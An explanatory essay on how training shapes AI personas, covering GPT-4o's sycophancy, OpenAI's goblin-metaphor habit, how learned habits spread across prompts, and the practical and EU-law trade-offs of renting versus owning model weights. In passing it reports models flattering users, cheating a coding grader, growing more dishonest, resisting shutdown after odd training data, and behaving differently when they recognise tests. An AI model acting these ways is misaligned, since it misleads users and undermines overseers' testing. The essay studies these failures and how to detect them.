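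The system prompt's instruction to "match the user's vibe" did not cause the problem, although the prompt was suspected at first. Aidan McLaughlin, who works at OpenAI, had written that the company launched the update with a system message that had unintended effects. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) compares the old prompt, which contained that instruction, with the new one, which began "Engage warmly yet honestly with the user". Willison later added an update saying OpenAI had confirmed that the instruction was not the cause and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround during the rollback.

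OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to training. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests, including one that added the reward based on users' ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A few days earlier, its shorter statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

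Adding a new reward can change which reply training favours. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a candid reply 2 points above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering reply 3 points ahead. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.9 and the ratings 0.1, the candid reply's combined score is 1.5 points higher. If both weights are 0.5, the flattering reply scores half a point higher, and training makes it more likely.

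OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that tested each change separately. The rollback restored more balanced behaviour, which is consistent with a cause in the weights but doesn't show which reward was responsible.

### The "Nerdy" reward

A year later the company traced the source of its models' metaphors about creatures, a much less harmful habit that proved harder to remove. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, including "Nerdy", whose system prompt asked for a playful and wise mentor. OpenAI trained its models in this style with a reward that, according to its report *Where the goblins came from* (2026), also favoured these metaphors. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs for the same task without them.

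Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. By the time OpenAI investigated GPT-5.4, the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's replies and 66.7 percent of "goblin" mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per reply as without it. The other third of mentions came from replies without the Nerdy personality. During training, mentions without the Nerdy prompt had grown by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it, even though the reward applied only when the prompt was present.

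OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward made goblins more common in the model's outputs, some of those outputs went into the supervised fine-tuning data, and the next model learned the habit from them. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) recreated the goblin habit in two small open models. They trained goblin mentions and three other behaviours under 15 system prompts, then tested each model under the other prompts. Habits trained under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other prompts. The further a training prompt moved the model's activations from their default, the more closely the habit stayed tied to that prompt. This correlation averaged 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

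A habit learned under a distinctive prompt like Nerdy should therefore have appeared mostly under that prompt. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, a model trained to mention goblins under a "Playful Mentor" prompt did so 62 percentage points more often with that prompt than with others. But when the model had already learned to mention goblins with no system prompt, the average gap across three prompts fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. This may be what happened at OpenAI once replies with goblins entered the general training data. It can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI also saw the habit spread during reinforcement learning.

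### Prompts as patches

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. For Codex, its coding tool, the company added a prompt instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, not to talk about goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The habit is still in the weights, so users who want the creatures back can delete the instruction with a command that OpenAI published.

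For both GPT-4o and GPT-5.5, a few lines of text in the prompt reduced the unwanted behaviour well before OpenAI could change the model. With Grok, according to xAI, the instructions caused the problem, so deleting them removed the cause. OpenAI's prompts reduced behaviour that came from the weights, so the company had to keep them in place until it had different weights to run. For GPT-4o that took about a day, because OpenAI could return to the previous version, which didn't have the fault. GPT-5.5 had no such version, so the lasting repair had to wait for a later model.

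A prompt may not suppress a trained habit completely. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B until, with no system prompt, it accepted every harmful request in their test. An explicit instruction to refuse such requests reduced acceptance to 26.2 percent, compared with zero for the original model. Mentioning goblins is also an unusually easy habit to suppress, because an instruction can name the words to avoid. An instruction such as "Don't flatter the customer" leaves the model to decide what counts as flattery, and training may have distorted that judgement.

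### Catching spread before release

Before OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it went ahead because its automated tests and user trials looked good. It has since said it will add such a test and treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

Standard benchmarks would probably have missed the damage. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, the warm models scored about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama 3.1 8B, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The damage appeared on open-ended questions and grew when users mentioned their feelings or beliefs. The support company's 200 messages from mistaken customers are a better test, and would be better still if some of the customers were upset.

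A developer can also inspect the training data. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) claims that neither people nor frontier models can effectively spot the warning signs by reading it. Later evidence is more favourable to the models. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues built 6,575 small datasets that look like ordinary training data but cause unexpected behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. On a sample of 64, machine-learning researchers predicted the effect 63 percent of the time and a frontier model 86 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

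That is useful for screening but would produce many false alarms. Suppose 2 percent of a developer's datasets have a harmful side effect, and the model classifies both harmful and harmless datasets correctly 86 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 datasets, it would flag 17 of the 20 harmful ones and 137 of the 980 harmless ones. Real audits are also harder than this test, because nobody tells the auditor which behaviours to consider. Ye and colleagues cite a case at Anthropic in which a dataset of business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, and the cause became known only after release.

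Activations can show signs of misalignment before replies do. When Wang and colleagues mixed wrong answers into good training data, the toxic-persona feature became clearly more active at 5 percent wrong answers, although they found no misalignment in their test of the model's behaviour. Misaligned replies appeared at 25 percent wrong answers for health advice and 75 percent for code. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used activations from before the narrow training to predict how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

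Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their toxic-persona result came from favourable conditions. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, a model could easily grade it, and the fine-tuning was brief. A feature for villains would not necessarily react to flattery or goblins. When the researchers ranked features without using their misalignment questions, the toxic persona and three sarcastic ones were still in the top 100, but someone would have had to read the list and recognise them as a problem.

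Training can also limit the spread directly. Zhao and colleagues add a penalty to the usual loss:

L = L_task + KL(original model ‖ trained model), with both models run under the default prompt.

Training can penalise changes to a model's default behaviour while leaving it free to change under the training prompt. Qwen3-4B was trained to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Without the penalty, it mentioned them in 56 percent of replies under that prompt and 39 percent under others. With the penalty, it mentioned them in 61 percent and 4.5 percent.

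The penalty also worked in reinforcement learning, on coding problems whose grader the model could cheat. Ordinary training led the model to cheat in 42 to 55 percent of its answers, even when the prompt forbade it. With the penalty, cheating fell to 0.2 percent or less under every prompt tested, and the model kept most of its gains in accuracy. A KL penalty on all the model's replies also stopped the cheating, but it prevented most of the gains in accuracy.

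The support company could use this method to keep a chatty tone out of the contracts its model drafts under another prompt. The method would not help with a trait that the company wants under every prompt, because the penalty keeps the default personality from changing.

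## What does a developer gain or lose by not holding the weights?

Only a developer who controls the training loss can use the penalty that kept goblins out of other prompts. A company that rents its model gives up that control, and in return the provider handles the hosting and much of the safety testing.

Suppose three companies want the same warm, candid support assistant. The first can only send text to a closed model and read its replies, the second fine-tunes a closed model through the provider's service, and the third fine-tunes an open-weight model and runs it on machines it owns or rents.

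| | Text access | Fine-tuning service | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the model | The provider | The provider, and the company through its examples | The company |
| How long a version lasts | Until the provider retires it | Until the provider retires the base model | As long as the company keeps a copy |
| What the company can inspect | Replies, and sometimes token probabilities | The same, plus training metrics | Weights and activations |
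| Who pays for hosting | The provider, which recovers the cost through its prices | The provider, sometimes with a surcharge | The company |
| Who pays for safety testing | The provider for the general model, the company for its own prompt | The provider for the base model, the company for the tuned version | The company, beyond whatever the publisher tested before release |

### Which providers still offer fine-tuning

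OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in steps. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On July 2, it excluded organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 2027.

Supervised fine-tuning was already limited to versions of GPT-4.1, according to a contributor to the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*. In another thread, *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a developer who creates characters with a tuned GPT-4.1 wrote that a prompt and retrieved documents weren't enough for a consistent personality. When GPT-4.1 leaves the API, that developer will have to find a prompt that works on a newer model or move to another provider.

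Google expanded its fine-tuning service on November 20, 2026, by making supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). The customer can set the number of passes over the data, the size of the adapter and the learning rate. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. Google keeps the adapter and gives the customer a model name and an endpoint, which is an address for sending requests. The customer can also test versions saved during training.

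In September 2026, Google Cloud added a preview of reinforcement learning to its console. Customers can define the reward with Python code or a judge model. The support company could therefore reward candour directly, though it would face the same risks from a flawed reward that OpenAI encountered with GPT-4o.

A fine-tuning service can also lag behind the provider's newest models. *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models* describes a production service running on tuned versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google then planned to shut down on June 17, 2026. At the time of the post, customers could not tune any Gemini 3 model. Google Cloud later opened a preview of tuning for two of the Flash models in a limited set of regions.

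Services that train open-weight models, such as Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker, carry less of this risk. If the service closes, the base model is still public, and a company that has kept its examples can train on them elsewhere.

### When the provider changes the model

A provider can change a persona by retiring a model or updating the one behind a name. Google offers aliases, general model names that point to the latest stable version. A company that uses an alias gets each new version, along with any change in manner. It can avoid this by requesting a fixed version, but only until Google retires that version. Google Cloud blocks new access and tuning a month before the retirement date, and requests made after that date typically return an error.

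Tuned versions expire on the same schedule. Cristobal, in *Will discontinuation of Gemini 2.0 flash expire tuned model*, found that a tuned Gemini model would expire on February 5, 2026, the date then set for its base model. Cristobal asked whether customers would have to pay for all the tuning again each time a base model retired. Google later moved the retirement of Gemini 2.0 Flash to June 1, which only delayed the problem.

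GPT-4o is the best-known case of a retirement that removed a personality people relied on. OpenAI dropped it from ChatGPT in August 2025 and restored it for paying subscribers after they protested. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes how some users had become attached to the model and its people-pleasing style. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It acknowledged that some users preferred the model's "conversational style and warmth", but said that only 0.1 percent still chose it each day.

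OpenAI said this feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. But OpenAI also removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, about four months after launching it. Business customers could keep using GPT-4o in their custom assistants until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

Developers using the API had longer. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in the API on January 14, 2027. This gave developers three months' notice, although OpenAI promises at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. In its schedule, OpenAI gives no reason for the shorter notice. Some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity to keep a model running after its shutdown date.

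A model's retirement date can also depend on which company hosts it. Patel (2026) had received notice that GPT-4o mini would retire on March 31, 2026, and asked in *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry* whether this applied to Microsoft's cloud, because a production service depended on the model. OpenAI's API is due to keep the model until January 2027.

A company that rents its model should store its prompt, test messages and a set of graded replies on its own systems. OpenAI set November 30, 2026, as the shutdown date for its prompt-storage feature and its evaluation tools, so customers who kept prompts or tests there had to move them. The graded replies matter because a company can't generate more from the old model once the provider retires it.

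Providers also police how people use their models. Since November 2026, a business using Gemini can attach an anonymous identifier to each end user's requests. Google Cloud says this helps it act against a single abusive user instead of the business's entire project. Without these identifiers, one user's misuse could interrupt the support assistant for everyone.

If a developer runs a downloaded model, nobody else can retire the assistant or change its manner, but the developer also has to fix its faults. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update, users got the better version without doing anything. A company running its own model would have to notice such a fault, find the cause and retrain.

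### What a clean test supports

Black-box testing can support a bound on the failure rate. Suppose each reply fails independently with probability p. The chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If 3,000 tests produce no failures, the upper bound on the true failure rate is 0.1 percent, because at any higher rate a clean run would occur less than 5 percent of the time. With 200 clean tests, the bound is 1.5 percent. A single failure among the 3,000 tests raises the bound from 0.1 to about 0.16 percent.

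The tests also have to be independent. A company could reach 3,000 by sending 100 messages 30 times each. If failure depends mainly on the message, those runs provide little more evidence than 100 tests, and the bound on the failure rate is closer to 3 percent. Grading errors also loosen the bound: if the judge model misses a fifth of the failures, 3,000 tests with no detected failures support a bound of only 0.125 percent.

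The bound applies only to inputs like those in the test, and only while the model is unchanged. After an update, the company has to repeat the test, and a small test set may not show that the model's manner has changed. Suppose the old version contradicts 150 of 200 mistaken customers and the new one contradicts 138. The drop is 6 percentage points, but the 95 percent margin of error is about 9, so the difference could be due to chance. With 2,000 messages, the margin would be about 3 points, small enough to detect a 6-point drop.

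Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Suppose the assistant recognises 99 percent of the test messages as artificial, and is careful whenever it does. Only 30 of the 3,000 clean tests are then evidence about ordinary use, and the bound for real customers is 10 percent. The company can reduce this problem by testing with real messages from its logs, along with the system prompt and documents that the assistant normally receives.

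### What access to the model's internals adds

A company with the weights can check whether the model has changed. It computes a checksum, a short code that in practice changes if any number in the file does, and compares it with the one recorded when the tests ran. It also needs to check the software, sampling settings and system prompt, which affect replies too. A company that rents a model sees only a version name and has to trust that the provider hasn't changed anything behind it.

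Even when every reply passes a test, the activations may show that some came closer to flattery than others. They may also show a problem before it appears in behaviour, as the toxic-persona feature did. A company could track its candour direction in every conversation and read the conversations with unusual values.

A developer with the weights could also check whether the model recognizes tests by training a probe on its activations to distinguish test messages from real ones. A successful probe would show that the model represents some difference between the two, though not that the difference affects its replies.

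A developer with access to the weights can compare them before and after training, without sending the model any test messages. The developer measures the cosine between the change in the weights and a direction for a known trait, such as the difference in weights between a candid copy of the model and a flattering one. In experiments, models trained on data that causes emergent misalignment usually, but not always, had a higher cosine with an "evil" direction than control models did. However, there is no obvious cosine above which a developer should reject a model.

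Neither reading trait directions in a model's activations nor comparing its weights can yet prove that it has a particular personality. Someone has to choose which traits to look for, and a direction for flattery may miss a new fault such as OpenAI's goblins. Researchers also establish what a direction means by observing behaviour, so the evidence has the same gaps as their tests. Trait directions can shift when the model takes on another persona, and a weight comparison could miss bad behaviour that arises from the model's reasoning in a particular conversation. Developers can best use these readings to decide what to test next.

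A fine-tuning customer can test the versions saved during training to see at which stage a fault appeared, but can't compare the versions' weights.

### When a modifier becomes a provider under EU law

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market. Under European Commission guidelines (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

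Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of data. If the original developer trained the support company's 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, the company would need to train it on about 5 trillion tokens to use a third as much computation. Training three times on ten thousand example conversations of 500 tokens each would use 15 million tokens.

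If a company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission uses a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models, and a third of 10²³ for all others. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the support company's training would take about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations, and even the lower threshold is tens of thousands of times that.

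This criterion measures computation rather than behaviour. Training GPT-4o on the wrong answers that made it broadly misaligned took only a tiny fraction of its original training computation. It is less clear whether such a change could still make the modifier a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original training computation. But *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes the third as a presumption within a case-by-case assessment. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation, but the Commission has based its enforcement on them since August 2, 2026.

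When a company fine-tunes a model through a provider's service, either of them might count as the modifier. The Commission says control over the weights may be an important factor, which points towards the provider. A system prompt involves no training, so it falls outside the criterion.

A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model has to document its changes, adopt a copyright policy for the data it used and publish a summary of that data. If the original model had systemic risk, the company also has to notify the Commission, assess that risk and reduce it. A company below the threshold may still have separate duties as the provider of an AI system, such as the finished support assistant.

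Developers who hold the weights can receive less documentation. The EU AI Act normally requires providers to give companies that build on their models information about capabilities, limitations and training data. It exempts the providers of many free and open-source models, but not those of models with systemic risk. The Act also lets companies that build on a model lodge a complaint if they think its provider has broken the rules.

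### What a prompt and an adapter cost

A persona prompt adds tokens to every request, while an adapter puts the persona into the model once. The comparison below uses Google Cloud's prices for Gemini 3.8 Flash that apply from January 1, 2027. On the global endpoint, a million input tokens cost $1.50, or $0.15 if Google has cached them (stored its earlier processing of the same text), and a million output tokens cost $7.50. Endpoints that keep processing in the US or the EU cost 10 percent more. A tuned model costs the same as the base model on the global endpoint and 1.5 times as much elsewhere.

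Suppose the support company handles 100,000 conversations a month with five replies in each, or 500,000 requests. Each request has 500 tokens of input besides the persona prompt and produces 200 tokens of output. The 1,000-token prompt then adds 500 million input tokens a month, which cost $750 at the full global price and $75 if cached.

| Total monthly bill | Global endpoint | US or EU endpoint |
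|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt, full price | $1,875 | $2,063 |
| Persona prompt, cached | $1,200 | $1,320 |
| Tuned model, no persona prompt | $1,125 | $1,856 |

On the global endpoint, the tuned model saves $750 a month compared with an uncached prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro was originally scheduled to retire one year after its release. Over that year, the tuned model would save $9,000 compared with an uncached prompt, but only $900 compared with a cached one. The saving has to cover the training, the example conversations and the extra safety tests.

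If the company has to keep its processing in the EU, the tuned model costs $536 a month more than a cached prompt. It also costs more than an uncached prompt once replies average over 300 tokens, because the surcharge applies to output too. Google bills a model's reasoning as output, so even a short reply can exceed 300 tokens.

A persona prompt may be too short to qualify for the cached price on its own, because Google's newer Gemini 4 models automatically cache only shared openings of at least 4,096 tokens. The company could reach that length by putting its product documentation right after the persona prompt, in the same order every time.

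The cost of an open-weight model depends mainly on the machine. *End-to-end guide*, a tutorial on Google's developer forum, shows a fine-tuned version of Gemma 4 31B running on a dedicated endpoint with one Nvidia H100 processor. A machine that stays on all month runs for about 730 hours, so it would have to cost $1.54 an hour to match the tuned Gemini model's $1,125. At ten times the traffic, the break-even price would rise to $15.41 an hour, if one processor could handle the load. The company would also have to pay engineers to keep the machine running.
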